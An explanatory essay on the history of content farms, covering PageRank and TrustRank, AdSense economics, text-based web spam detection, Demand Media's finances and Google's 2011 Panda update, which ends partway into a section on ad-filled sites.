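# Content farms, search engines and AI-generated web text: what the earlier contest predicts about the present one

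## How search ranking and advertising made cheap pages pay, 1998 to 2006

A content farm publishes large numbers of cheap web pages on subjects it picks for the search traffic and advertising money they will draw. The best-known farms developed in the second half of the 2000s. They paid freelance writers a few dollars an article, and their pages spread through Google's results until Google began to demote them in 2011. Since late 2022, language models, programs that produce fluent text on request, have cut the cost of such an article to almost nothing, and content farms have returned with software in place of the writers.

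Some content farms were made-for-advertising sites, which exist to show advertisements and offer little or no original content, though others published thin original articles. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages and links so that they rank higher in search results. Plenty of SEO is harmless, such as giving a page a title that describes it. A content farm goes further by choosing its topics based on what people search for.

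A content farm needs a search engine that sends visitors to unknown pages and an advertiser who will pay for those visitors, and both were in place by 2003.

### How a search engine finds and orders pages

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Programs called crawlers download pages and follow their links to other pages. An indexer then lists, for every word, the pages that contain it and where it occurs on each. When someone enters a query, the engine uses this index to find matching pages, then sorts them, a step called ranking.

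In 1998, Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* described how their prototype, Google, ranked 24 million pages. The program counted how often a query word appeared in a page's title, address, body text and the text of links pointing to it, and gave each kind of appearance its own weight. Repeating a word raised a page's score only up to a limit. The program then combined this text score with a second score, PageRank, which was based only on links.

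PageRank treats a link as a vote, and a vote from a highly ranked page counts for more. A page also splits its vote among all the pages it links to. In the version where the scores of all pages add up to one, the score of a page A, to which pages T1 to Tn link, is:

score(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [score(T1)/links(T1) + … + score(Tn)/links(Tn)]

Here N is the number of pages on the web, links(T1) is the number of links going out of T1, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Since each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Brin and Page explained the score using an imaginary surfer who clicks on links at random and now and then gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's score is the chance of finding the surfer there.

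Brin and Page also observed that people would look at only the first few tens of results, however many pages matched. A high ranking was therefore very valuable to anyone who could make money from visits.

### What a visit earns, and when a page pays

Until 2003 a small site had no easy way to make money from advertising. At the start of June that year, Google (2003) still offered advertisements for content pages only to publishers with more than 20 million page views a month. The self-service version of AdSense, which opened on 18 June, removed that threshold. A publisher applied online, waited for approval and pasted a few lines of HTML into its pages. In the launch release, Google (2003) promised advertisements matched to the content of each page, from a pool of more than 100,000 advertisers, and payment for every click.

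Google's editors reviewed each AdSense applicant and continued to monitor sites afterwards. The first rules barred "personal pages", which led Dash (2003), in *Google AdSense launches*, to ask what makes a site personal. But Google was moving towards sites with less content, and within months it was also selling advertisements on parked domains, which are registered names with no real site behind them (Google, 2003).

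ClickZ's *Google Starts Self-Service for Content Ads* reported that publishers earned money for clicks, whether or not the visitor then bought anything. Advertisers bid for clicks at auction, so the price varied with the subject. Discover's *Emerging Technology* contrasted home video equipment, where sellers bid high, with used copies of Hegel. A publisher who wanted money rather than readers could therefore choose subjects by the price of their clicks. Most publishers earned little. Google's *Celebrating 10 years of shared success* (2013) reported that more than two million publishers had earned over $7 billion in the previous year, or very roughly $3,500 each.

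Whether a cheap page is worth making comes down to one inequality. The page pays if

visits × revenue per visit × share of traffic left > cost

*Visits* means the total number of visits the page would draw over its life if the search engine took no action against it. *Revenue per visit* is what the publisher earns from advertising on an average visit, though the trade usually quotes it per thousand visits. Under AdSense it depended on how often visitors clicked, what advertisers bid, and how much of the bid Google passed on. The *share of traffic left* is 1 if the engine leaves the page alone, 0 if it removes the page, and somewhere in between if it ranks the page lower. *Cost* covers writing or generating the page, plus its portion of hosting and domain fees. Dividing cost by revenue per visit gives the break-even visits, the number of actual visits the page needs to cover its cost.

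A publisher with thousands of pages only needs revenue to exceed cost on average, so a few lucky pages can cover the losses on the rest. The cost of a page also determines how well demotion works. Losing half its traffic may make an expensive page unprofitable, but a page that costs almost nothing can still profit from a small fraction of its traffic, so the search engine has to remove nearly all of it to make the publisher stop.

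### The first machine-made pages

Software could already produce pages at that price. Brin and Page mentioned in an appendix that there could be "an infinite amount of machine generated content", but did not pursue the point because indexing what people wrote seemed useful enough. They also complained about companies that specialised in manipulating search engines for profit.

The simplest trick was keyword stuffing, which meant padding a page with popular search terms unrelated to its subject. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) describes a pornography site that adds thousands of keywords to its home page in a colour that makes them invisible to visitors. The crawler still reads them, so people searching for other things land on the site.

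Spammers also manipulated the links that search engines used to rank pages. A link farm is a group of sites that link to one another, or all to one target, to raise their own rank or the target's. Under the PageRank formula, every page, even one with no incoming links, receives a minimum score of 0.15/N, where N is the total number of pages, and passes 85% of its score along its links. A thousand empty pages that link only to one target therefore raise its score to about 850 times the minimum. Google's *Detecting spam to bring you relevant and reliable results* attributes the later trade in links, in which spammers paid each other for them, to the publication of PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues described the cruder farms as easy to spot by eye, with thousands of host names like "buy-canon-rebel-300d-lens-case" that all led to a single machine.

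A spam page also needed some text. Programs drew words at random from a dictionary, stitched together sentences copied from other sites, or reworded a copied article by swapping in synonyms. Spammers posted the results on free blogging services, and people called these spam blogs "splogs". Miller (2005), a blogger who followed search results for his own name, kept finding splogs made of "soups of random links and excerpts", some of them from his own writing. One, supposedly about Vancouver hotels, stayed online for months although he kept reporting it.

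Measurements suggest that there was a lot of web spam. Kolari (2007), in *Pings, Spings, Splogs and the Splogosphere*, studied 8.8 million pings, the automatic notices with which a blog announces a new post, that one server received over four days in January 2007. Spam accounted for 53% of them, and for 64% of those from English-language blogs, down from about 75% a year earlier. Pings reflect how often spam blogs posted and are a poor guide to how many people read them. For web pages in general, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, checked by hand a random sample of the English pages among 105 million that Microsoft's MSN Search had crawled in August 2004, and found that 13.8% were spam. The figure was about 70% in the .biz domain, and they found no spam in .edu. They considered their numbers conservative because MSN's crawler already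 discarded some spam.

Search companies had reasons both to tolerate spam and to fight it. Brin and Page had predicted in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". MediaPost's *Google And The Benefits Of Search Engine Spam* (2006), a summary of a column by Shari Thurow, suggested that Google put few resources into fighting link farms, perhaps because it earned money from the advertisements on them. MarTech's *AdSense Turns 10* (2013) said the programme let good new sites fund themselves and also produced "made for AdSense" sites that Google then had to fight. But *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, pointed out that spam enlarges the index and increases the resources needed to answer every query. Ntoulas and colleagues reckoned that, with spam at 13.8% of pages, an engine that could not recognise it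 was wasting a seventh of its resources.

### TrustRank: spreading trust from checked sites

People can recognise blatant spam fairly easily, but they can't inspect the whole web. Gyöngyi and colleagues, two researchers at Stanford and one at Yahoo, proposed having people check a small number of sites and using links to assess the rest. Their method, TrustRank, relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Bad pages often link to good ones, so linking to a good page doesn't show that a page is itself good.

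1. Pick candidates. Trust will flow outwards along links, so the useful starting points are sites from which one can reach many others. The algorithm finds them by running PageRank with every link reversed.
2. Have an expert examine the candidates and keep only the good ones, the seeds.
3. Divide a total score of 1 equally among the seeds and give every other site 0.
4. Let each site split its score equally among the sites it links to. Multiply what arrives by 0.85, and hand the remaining 0.15 back to the seeds.
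5. Repeat step 4, 20 times in their experiments.

Trust falls with distance from the seeds because of the 0.85 factor. A site that links to many others also passes less trust to each, on the theory that people who add hundreds of links choose them less carefully. Mathematically, this is PageRank, except that the minimum score PageRank gives to every page goes only to the seeds, so a thousand empty pages have no score to pass on. Brin and Page had written in 1998 that giving the minimum to a chosen group of pages could make the system nearly impossible to mislead.

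A link from a good page to a bad one could distort the scores. In an example by Gyöngyi and colleagues with seven pages, pages 1 to 4 were good, pages 5 to 7 were bad, and pages 2 and 4 were the seeds. The seeds scored highest, at 0.18 and 0.15. But bad page 5 scored 0.13, ahead of good page 3 at 0.12, because page 4 linked to it. Good page 1 scored 0 because no page linked to it. Spammers could get links from good pages by posting them on unmoderated message boards. They could also set up what the researchers called honey pots, which were pages with useful content, such as copied Unix manuals, that attracted links from good pages and contained hidden links to spam.

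The researchers ran a full-scale test on everything the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, grouped into 31 million sites. Spam dominated the top of their list of candidate seed sites because spammers had copied an entire web directory, including its outgoing links. The researchers discarded every candidate not listed in a major directory, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178 as seeds, each run by an identifiable institution or company.

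To test TrustRank, the researchers sorted all sites by PageRank, cut the list into 20 bands with equal total PageRank, and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the second band was spam, even though it held the sites ranked roughly 90th to 750th on the web. The researchers then cut the TrustRank list into bands of the same sizes and found virtually no spam in the top five. Under TrustRank, spam sites from PageRank's second band fell by seven bands on average, while good sites mostly stayed in place.

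TrustRank did much less lower in the ranking. Its top ten bands combined were 86% good, compared with 82% for the whole sample. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all a score of zero, whether they were honest new sites or spam. It could clean up the first page of results, but it provided little information about obscure sites. The samples per band were also small, and one author did all the judging.

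### Detecting spam from the text

Ntoulas and colleagues, at UCLA and Microsoft Research, asked whether the text of spam pages differs from that of other pages, and did not use the link graph in their main tests. Fetterly and colleagues, an overlapping group, had shown in 2004 that machine-generated pages are often statistical outliers. Ntoulas's group tested many more properties on the 17,168 hand-judged English pages, of which 2,364 were spam.

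Most of the features correspond to a particular spamming trick. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely spam than not, because search engines gave weight to titles and spammers stuffed them with keywords. Unusually long words were a sign of search terms run together, such as "freemp3", and every page in the sample whose words averaged ten letters was spam. Compression revealed repetition, because a program like GZIP stores a repeated passage as a short reference to its first occurrence, so repetitive pages shrink more than others. The typical page shrank to about half its size, and 70% of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less were spam.

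Random text called for a subtler measure. Ntoulas and colleagues counted how often each run of n consecutive words, usually three or four, occurred in their whole collection, and scored a page with k such runs by

−(1/k) × sum of log P(run)

where P is the run's share of all runs in the collection. A high score means that the page consists of word sequences people rarely write. Spam was commoner at both ends of the scale: random word salad scored high, and endlessly repeated stock phrases scored low.

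The best single feature, compression, caught only 27.9% of the spam and misclassified 2,068 pages in total. So the researchers fed all the features to a program that builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests on feature values that classifies each page as spam or not. They trained it on nine tenths of the pages and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth held out each time until every page had been tested. One tree caught 82.1% of the spam. They then trained ten trees in succession, each time giving extra weight to the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combined the ten trees' votes. This method caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 86.2%, and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages, or 1.3%.

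These results are strong for 2006, but they have a major limitation. The test pages came from the same crawl as the training pages, so spammers had not yet been able to respond to the method. Ntoulas and colleagues noted that a spammer could defeat one of their counts of common words by repeating a single common word, so they added a second count to guard against this.

### Pages that read like ordinary prose

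A more thorough response was to hire people to write the pages. All these text features measure how far a page departs from normal writing, so they would miss a freelancer's hasty article on removing wine stains. Its words have ordinary lengths, it compresses like other prose, and its three-word sequences are ones that people use. It would also have passed a grammar check. Ntoulas and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have checked grammar and eventually meaning, but that doing so required too much computation.

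Links were not much help either, because people link to serviceable how-to pages and those links pass trust to them. The judges in both studies also looked for intent to mislead the search engine rather than for poor content. Gyöngyi and colleagues found 13 sites in their sample that lacked useful content and owed their PageRank to automatic links from banner advertisements, but they counted all 13 as good because they saw no sign of spamming.

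In the inequality, paying writers raised the cost of a page but restored the share of traffic that the filters had taken away. Companies such as Demand Media built large businesses this way. *Google Answers Search Result Quality Complaints* (Prince, 2011) reported that in January 2011 Matt Cutts, the engineer who spoke for Google on spam, said Google had mostly beaten back "pure webspam". The complaints he was answering concerned content farms, which Gruber (2011) called "low-quality ham" rather than spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Next Target* (2011) reported that Google's newest page classifier still checked for repeated spammy words. A month later, Google made a change that did hurt the farms. Cutts said in an interview recorded in Search Engine Land's *SMX Advanced Liveblog* that the change came from Google's search quality group, not its web spam team.

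## The content farm business, 2006 to 2011

Richard Rosenblatt and Shawn Colo founded Demand Media, the best known of the content farms, in Santa Monica, California, in 2006. It began work that May by buying eHow, a site of how-to instructions, and eNom, a registrar (a company that sells domain names). It went public in January 2011. Public companies in the United States must publish their accounts and answer the regulator's questions about them, so Demand Media left an unusually good record of what cheap pages cost and earned.

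### From search query to article

According to Poynter, a journalism institute, Demand Media estimated how much revenue each article would bring in before anyone wrote it. Most publishers instead pay for an article and hope people will read it.

Demand Media needed to know what people were searching for. *Demand Media's IPO*, a commentary by the search journalist Danny Sullivan in Search Engine Land, quotes the company's share prospectus on where it got this data. Some came from the queries that brought visitors to the company's own sites, and some was licensed from other firms, which the company didn't name. The company also valued eNom for its data on internet users' interests.

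An algorithm then matched the queries with advertising prices. It compared the most popular search terms with the keywords that advertisers were paying to appear beside, according to *News Ex Machina*, a WNYC radio programme with Daniel Roth, who wrote about the system for *Wired* in 2009. Poynter added that the company wanted each article to be distinctive enough to rank high, which favoured subjects that few good pages covered.

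In the break-even inequality, search volume and competition give an article's expected visits, and advertisers' bids give the expected revenue per visit. Multiplying the two over the years the article stays online gives its expected lifetime revenue. Demand Media said in its annual report for 2011, *Form 10-K*, that it aimed for a predicted return above a set minimum.

The algorithm produced keywords, which still had to be turned into titles. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a second algorithm made strings of words, and that editors were paid 8 cents for each string they made into a title. At that rate, an editor had to finish 125 titles in an hour to earn $10.

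Approved titles went onto an online list, where writers searched by category and claimed the ones they wanted. Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011) reports a backlog of 150,000 assignments on one day in 2010, including work for editors and videographers. Editors reviewed each finished article and checked its facts and references, and software checked it for plagiarism. This account of the process comes from the annual report, which the company wrote in early 2012, when it had good reason to stress its editing.

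Reports of the fee for an article range from $5 to $20. The Christian Science Monitor gave an average of $15, while Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) put the range at $5 to $15. Demand Media could hire at these rates partly because so many journalists were out of work. In a passage of its prospectus found by the domain-name trade site Domain Incite, the company acknowledged that it had benefited from "the weak overall labor market" and from layoffs at newspapers, conditions it didn't expect to last. One such recruit, who wrote *In Demand* for the Columbia Journalism Review, had looked for reporting jobs in New York and Washington without success before answering one of the company's advertisements.

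Malik, in *Inside the Mind of Demand Media's Richard Rosenblatt*, likened the business to Michael Dell's just-in-time production of computers. Demand Media similarly commissioned nothing until it had evidence that people wanted it, but it relied on a forecast, whereas Dell built each computer for a customer who had already ordered it.

### Output and income

In 2009 Demand Media was aiming for a million items a month, and many later accounts give this target as its actual output. Its output stayed far below the target throughout the period its prospectus covers. Poynter reported about 4,000 items a day in 2009. TheDomains' *Demand Media Files for Its IPO Today* (2010) quotes the prospectus as giving an average of over 5,700 articles and videos a day for the second quarter of 2010. In a letter to the regulator that October, Demand Media (2010) put the third quarter at 6,300 a day, or about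 190,000 a month, which is less than a fifth of the target. Fortune's 2010 article gave too low a figure, 20,000 new items a month.

Even so, Demand Media's library grew quickly. *Demand Media files for IPO* (Roizen, 2010) listed 2 million articles and 200,000 videos. In June 2010 the company's own sites had 86 million visitors and 550 million page views, which made them the 17th largest web property in the United States. The company also supplied articles to newspaper sites, including *USA Today*'s, where some readers saw its work under a more familiar name.

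Articles were only part of Demand Media's business. Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), a blog post by an employee of the rival Answers.com, calculated from the prospectus that the company's own websites brought in $73 million of its $198 million revenue in 2009. Much of the rest came from selling domain names. The $73 million included revenue from many undeveloped sites that carried little except advertisements. eHow brought in roughly $26 million in 2009 and about $24 million in the first half of 2010.

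Google supplied much of the audience and the money. Search engines sent about 40% of the page views on the company's own sites in the second quarter of 2010, and most of those came from Google. Google alone sent 60% of eHow's page views. Google's advertising arrangements provided 18% of the company's total revenue in 2009 and 26% in the first half of 2010. Their share of advertising revenue, excluding domain names, rose from 44% to 58%.

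### What one article had to earn

Suppose the company paid a writer $15 for an eHow article. CNNMoney's *Demand Media IPO* (2010) took from the prospectus that the company's own sites earned an average of $11.81 per thousand page views, or about 1.2 cents a view. Dividing the cost by the revenue per view gives

$15 ÷ $0.01181 = 1,270 page views

The break-even formula uses visits, but the company published page views. The two are probably close for eHow, since Low (2011) noted in a post on the company's finances that its typical user arrived and left almost at once. If some visitors looked at a second page, the article needed fewer than 1,270 visitors to break even.

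The company also had to pay for titles and editing on top of the writer's fee. *Demand Media to invest up to $75m in content* (Murphy, 2010) reported that it planned to spend $50 million to $75 million on content in 2011. If output had stayed at 6,300 items a day, that would be $22 to $33 an item, an average that includes videos, which probably raise it. At those costs, an article needed roughly 1,900 to 2,800 page views to break even.

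How hard this was depended on how long the article kept attracting readers. Demand Media wrote mostly on what it called "evergreen" subjects, such as how to hang a door, which don't go out of date as news does. It spread the cost of each article over five years in its accounts, and CNNMoney's *Demand Media IPO* (2010) reported that the company put the average useful life at 5.4 years. Over five years, 1,270 page views is 0.7 a day, and 2,800 is about 1.5 a day. A page could therefore pay for itself on a question that very few people asked, provided that Google sent most of them to that page.

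Demand Media was less than five years old, so in October 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) asked it to explain its estimate of an article's average life, which an earlier draft had given as 5.5 years. The company replied that it had page-view and revenue records for evergreen articles published as far back as 2000 by businesses it later bought. A venture capitalist quoted in Los Angeles Business Journal's *Will an IPO Still Be In Demand* (2011) thought that most of the revenue came in the first year or two. If an article earned revenue for only two years, the more expensive version would have needed almost four views a day to cover its cost.

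The company published actual results for one batch, the articles it made for eHow between July and September 2008. By June 2010 they had earned an internal rate of return of 58%. Managing Greatness took this to mean that they had earned back their cost plus 58%. An internal rate of return is normally the annual rate at which later income, discounted back to the start, equals the original cost. The difference hardly matters here, because if the income arrived evenly over the roughly 22 months, an annual rate of 58% also means that the articles had earned about one and a half times their cost. They would have paid for themselves after about 15 months.

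This batch didn't need five years, but as Managing Greatness pointed out, Demand Media may have picked its best quarter. The company said it chose these articles because they were the oldest made with the core of its current process. The rate excluded the cost of servers and other infrastructure, but it also excluded what Demand Media called indirect revenue, which came from advertisements on home pages and category pages and made up 37% of eHow's revenue in the third quarter of 2010.

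A farm that works this way pays for content before earning revenue from it. Demand Media told the SEC that a new article took one to three months to start drawing traffic. Articles and videos acquired during the third quarter of 2010 directly produced only about 1% of that quarter's content revenue, and nearly all the rest came from older material. Its business therefore depended on Google continuing to rank its pages as before.

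### Other ways to pay for cheap articles

Publishers were writing for search traffic before Demand Media existed. MediaShift's *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (2010) pointed out that About.com and Weblogs Inc. had already built content around popular search terms. The newer companies shared the belief that online articles could make money only in enormous quantities.

Content farms differed in who took the financial risk. Associated Content, which Yahoo bought in 2010, let contributors choose their own subjects. It paid a small upfront fee for some articles, plus an amount based on page views. Revenue-sharing sites such as HubPages and Suite101 paid writers a portion of the advertising income, so a writer whose page failed had worked for nothing. Because these sites could break even on a page that earned almost nothing, they had much less reason than Demand Media to reject weak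 articles. Demand Media paid fixed fees, which gave it a reason to forecast demand before ordering an article.

Established companies wanted the same traffic. *Demand Media's Planet of the Algorithms* (RealClearMarkets, 2011) reported that Yahoo and AOL were introducing their own versions of the model to cut the cost of content. AOL's version was Seed, a site where freelancers took on assignments.

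### The dispute over quality

The name "content farm" caught on at the end of 2009. Poynter (2010) traced it to a post on 13 December by Richard MacManus, editor of the technology site ReadWriteWeb, who thought media companies, bloggers and Google should all be worried. Rosen (2009), a journalism professor who interviewed Rosenblatt that month, had found the *Wired* article about Demand Media both fascinating and scary. MediaShift quoted Jason Fry, a former *Wall Street Journal* columnist, as saying, "If you want to know how our profession ends, look at Demand Media".

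Critics feared that cheap content would drive out good content, and the arithmetic shows how it could. If a more careful article on the same subject costs $300, it needs about 25,000 page views to break even at $11.81 per thousand, twenty times as many as the $15 article. If the search engine can't distinguish them by quality, the two get similar traffic and only the cheap one makes a profit, so the careful publisher drops the subject.

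This argument works only if the cheap articles were worse than the pages they displaced. Demand Media's managers said that for many questions there were no pages to displace, because nobody else had answered them. In the annual report, the company claimed that people often found incomplete or inaccurate information because demand for very specific answers had outgrown the supply. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithms, similarly told the *Financial Times* that if someone fills an information gap, "it's good for the world" (quoted by Sullivan).

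Peter Berger, who ran Suite101, disputed how critics measured quality. He argued, in remarks reproduced in Managing Greatness' *Peter Berger Explains Demand Media* (2010), that searchers want to reach the answer in as few clicks as possible. If so, short visits and heavy dependence on search engines are normal for a reference site and don't show that its pages are poor. Stack Overflow, a respected site where programmers answer each other's questions, got 85% of its traffic from Google.

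Berger was right about the measure, but Sullivan had found better evidence against eHow. One eHow page listed three articles on applying for a credit card online. Two were titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online", and the third title had the same words in a different order. Sullivan could see no reason to have more than one except to catch slightly different searches, which might have broken Google's rules. Sullivan still thought the company had plenty of good, helpful articles as well as plenty of substandard ones.

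The same selection process could pick both questions that no page answered well and questions that many pages already answered. The first kind looks profitable because there is little competition for the visits. The second can look profitable too if advertisers will pay a lot for the clicks, as they will for questions about credit cards. The managers' defence is plausible for the obscure how-to questions but weak for the lucrative ones. Accuracy would raise a page's forecast revenue only if it helped the page to rank, and in 2010 it probably didn't help much.

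In March 2011, co-founder Colo was still defending Demand Media, telling a conference in London that it was not "polluting Google" (*Demand Media reports first profits in 2010 results*, 2011).

### Google's conflict of interest

Google decided how many people saw an eHow page and, through AdSense, kept a share of the page's advertising income. Demand Media (2010) told the SEC that it negotiated the split directly with Google and other advertising networks. Google would lose some of its own income if it ranked eHow lower.

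Payment by the click may also have rewarded pages with incomplete answers, because a reader who finds half an answer has more reason to try the advertisement next to it than one who finds a complete answer.

Going by the percentages in its prospectus, Demand Media received about $36 million from Google in 2009 and roughly $30 million in the first half of 2010. This money was vital to Demand Media but small compared with the billions Google was paying publishers each year by 2013. Google would have had more at stake in cheaply made pages as a whole than in any one company. It also had a strong reason to act against such pages, because it earned money from advertisements on its own results pages, and people who kept finding poor results might switch to another search engine.

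Outsiders can't easily tell whether the conflict affected Google's rankings. When the prospectus appeared in August 2010, Sullivan saw no sign of a serious crackdown, despite months of loud complaints. Google may have delayed because it didn't want to lose income, or because its older spam filters weren't built to judge ordinary prose. Google's Matt Cutts had said that a ranking change in May 2010 involved looking for signals that separate quality from content farms. Sullivan expected Google to go further, and in 2011 it did, at some cost to its advertising income. If the conflict had any effect, it probably delayed the change.

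Google held most of the power in its relationship with Demand Media, eHow's owner. It could send eHow fewer visitors or decline to renew the advertising contract, which ran until the second quarter of 2012. Demand Media warned investors about both risks in its prospectus, and said that search engines might decide its content was unacceptable.

### The flotation

Demand Media applied to sell shares on 6 August 2010, hoping to raise up to $125 million. Its prospectus showed losses of $14 million in 2008 and $22 million in 2009, which surprised people who had heard that the company was highly profitable.

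Demand Media's accounting made its losses look smaller. Because the company spread the cost of each article over five years, a $15 article added only $3 to a full year's expenses. According to Fortune's 2010 article, no other online media company seemed to do this. The method is defensible if articles earn money for five years, which is why the SEC had pressed the company on that estimate. Demand Media also reported an adjusted profit, $37 million for 2009, that excluded even the $3. In a letter of 30 December, the SEC (2010) called content a significant and recurring cost and asked how a figure that excluded it could be a meaningful measure of performance.

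Demand Media went public on 25 January 2011 at $17 a share, raising $151 million, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new share offerings. Days earlier, Google had said publicly that it intended to do more about low-quality content, including content farms. The shares still closed their first day of trading at $22.65, which valued the company at nearly $1.9 billion, compared with $1.56 billion for the New York Times Company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media shares jump 33% in trading debut* (2011). That valuation included its eNom business as well as the articles.

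On 22 February 2011, Demand Media reported its first quarterly profit, $1 million for the last three months of 2010. It lost $5.3 million on revenue of $252.9 million over the full year, according to socalTECH's *Demand Media Reports Profit* (2011). Google changed how it ranked search results in the same week as the earnings report.

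## Google's Panda update of 2011 and what it achieved

On 24 February 2011, Google announced a ranking change that noticeably altered the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), the change lowered the rankings of sites that added little for users, copied from other sites or were "just not very useful", and raised those of sites with original research, reporting and analysis. Google named no companies, but the Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) connected the change with content farms such as eHow. SEO writers also called it the Farmer update, but the lasting name was Panda, after the Google engineer Navneet Panda.

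Google's evidence that Panda worked came from a Chrome extension, released a week earlier, that let people block sites from their search results. Google hadn't used the extension's data in making the change, but later found that Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This suggests that Panda caught sites that annoyed people. However, the extension was only a week old, and the people who install such a tool aren't typical searchers. The comparison also couldn't show how many good sites had dropped in the rankings, since few people would have blocked those.

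In April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide. Singhal (2011) announced that Google had also begun using data on blocked sites when it was confident, and that Panda now reached obscure sites it couldn't assess before. These additions affected about 2% of American queries. In August, Google introduced Panda in other languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

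### How Google scored a site

Google's older spam filters missed hasty but fluent articles, and to catch them Google needed something closer to a reader's opinion. *More guidance on building high-quality sites*, which Singhal published for Google in May 2011, lists 23 questions that Google's engineers asked themselves as they wrote their quality algorithms. They include whether you would trust the information in the article, give the site your credit card number, or expect to see the article in a printed magazine.

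Three of the questions closely match how content farms worked. They are whether a site chooses topics by guessing what might rank well, whether it has overlapping articles on one topic with slightly different keywords, and whether it outsources mass-produced content to so many writers that individual pages get little care. Danny Sullivan had found such overlapping articles on eHow.

A program can't directly judge whether an article is trustworthy, so it needs signals, which are properties it can measure. Singhal kept the signals secret so that publishers couldn't game them, and SEO writers tried to work them out from the questions. Blind Five Year Old's *Translating Panda Questions*, for instance, took the question about trust as a reference to PageRank, mostly because that question came first on the list.

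One way to get from opinions to signals is to have people rate a sample of sites and then train a model to predict their ratings. Google had applied for a patent on such a method in March 2008. Bill Slawski, who blogged about search patents, described it in *Might Quality Ratings Influence Web Page Rankings?*:

1. Human raters score a site's pages from 1 to 5, and the system combines their scores into a rating for the site.
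2. The system records measurable signals for each rated site, such as its PageRank and how often people click on it in search results.
3. It builds a model of how the signals relate to the ratings.
4. It applies the model to sites that nobody has rated.

Slawski noticed that the raters' criteria, such as originality, copying and spelling, resembled Singhal's questions, but he warned that the patent "definitely doesn't explain exactly" how Panda works.

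Better evidence emerged in 2025 from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. Two exhibits are notes of calls in which Google engineers explained the company's ranking to an expert in the case. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim recalled founding Google's page quality team 17 years earlier, around the time content farms became a problem. He said that for most signals, Google takes data such as page content, clicks and human raters' labels and performs a regression (fits a formula that predicts one quantity from others), which is the general method of the 2008 patent.

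Kim also remembered farms paying students 50 cents an article, far less than the $5 to $20 that Demand Media reportedly paid. He may have been thinking of farms that paid less, or he may have misremembered the price.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the other engineer, Pandu Nayak, said that Google had judged a page's quality partly by its incoming links. Content farms still got into the results, so Google's engineers had to develop new signals to promote better pages.

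Both engineers discussed Q* (pronounced "Q star"), Google's measure of page quality. Kim said it mostly stays the same whatever the query and depends largely on the site, which makes it mainly a site-level signal, a quality score given to a whole website and applied to all its pages. PageRank is one input to Q*. Kim described PageRank as relating to a page's distance from a known good source, which sounds more like TrustRank than the 1998 PageRank formula.

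Neither exhibit mentions Panda, and Google could have changed Q* a lot since 2011. The engineers also had a reason to stress how valuable the signals were and how easily rivals could copy them, because the case concerned what Google should have to share with competitors. But they had little reason to invent the connection between content farms and the quality team.

Google has long said that raters' scores don't directly affect the ranking of any individual site. Hobo, an SEO site, argued that this is hard to reconcile with another document from the case, which showed that the scores help train a newer ranking model called RankEmbed. Both statements can be true, because a rater's low score for a site becomes one of many examples from which the model learns, and the site's ranking then depends on what the model predicts.

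Singhal of Google confirmed in his May post that low-quality content on part of a site could hurt the rankings of the whole site, including its stronger pages. Gary Illyes, also of Google, later said much the same, describing how it took the "quality of the whole site into account when ranking pages" (quoted by Hobo).

Panda's site-level score changed the economics of content farms. Before Panda, the most a site could lose on a bad article was what it had paid for it. With a site-level score, a bad article can also reduce traffic to every other article on the site, so even an article that a revenue-sharing site got for free can lose it money.

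### What Panda's own patents add

Navneet Panda's name is on two later patents that describe site-level scores in more detail. SEO writers paid most attention to *Ranking search results* (Panda and Ofitserov, 2014), which Google applied for in September 2012. Its method adjusts a page's score by a factor for the group of pages it belongs to, based on how many independent links point to the group and how many searches refer to it. The trade site Search Engine Roundtable doubted that this was the Panda algorithm and pointed out that a patent doesn't show that a company uses the method (*Google's Navneet Panda Gets A Published Patent*, 2014).

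Panda, Ofitserov and Zhu (2017), in *Ranking Search Results*, based the factor on how visitors behave. Their system counts how often people repeat a search and click on the same page again, and how often they go to the site directly without searching. It can also measure how long they stay before returning to the search results. It combines these into a factor M for the site, and adjusts any page whose initial score is above a threshold T:

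new score = T + M × (initial score − T)

Another formula applies above a second, higher threshold. If T is 10 and a poor site has an M of 0.4, a page on that site with an initial score of 12 drops only to 10.8, but a page with a score of 30 drops to 18. A page with a score of 20 on a site whose M is 1 now ranks above it. The poor site's highest-scoring pages therefore lose the most. The method does not change the score when someone is searching for that particular page or site, so they can still find it.

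If Google used signals like these, it risked demoting good reference sites. Peter Berger of Suite101 had argued that someone who wants a quick answer should be able to find it and leave. A person who has used a page to remove a wine stain may not visit it again for years, even if the advice was good.

### Ad-filled sites before and after

Moore, Leontiadis and Christin were already collecting search results when Google launched Panda. For *Fashion Crimes* (2011), they gathered more than 60 million search results and tweets between 24 July 2010 and 24 April 2011 to study sites that exploit trending searches, the subjects that suddenly become popular when a news story breaks. Some of these sites spread malware, and others were made-for-advertising sites.

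Every hour, the researchers added Google's 20 "hot" searches to their own list. They ran each search on Google and Yahoo every four hours, continuing for up to three days after it left Google's list. Yahoo was by then showing the same results as Microsoft's Bing, so they had two independent search engines to compare.

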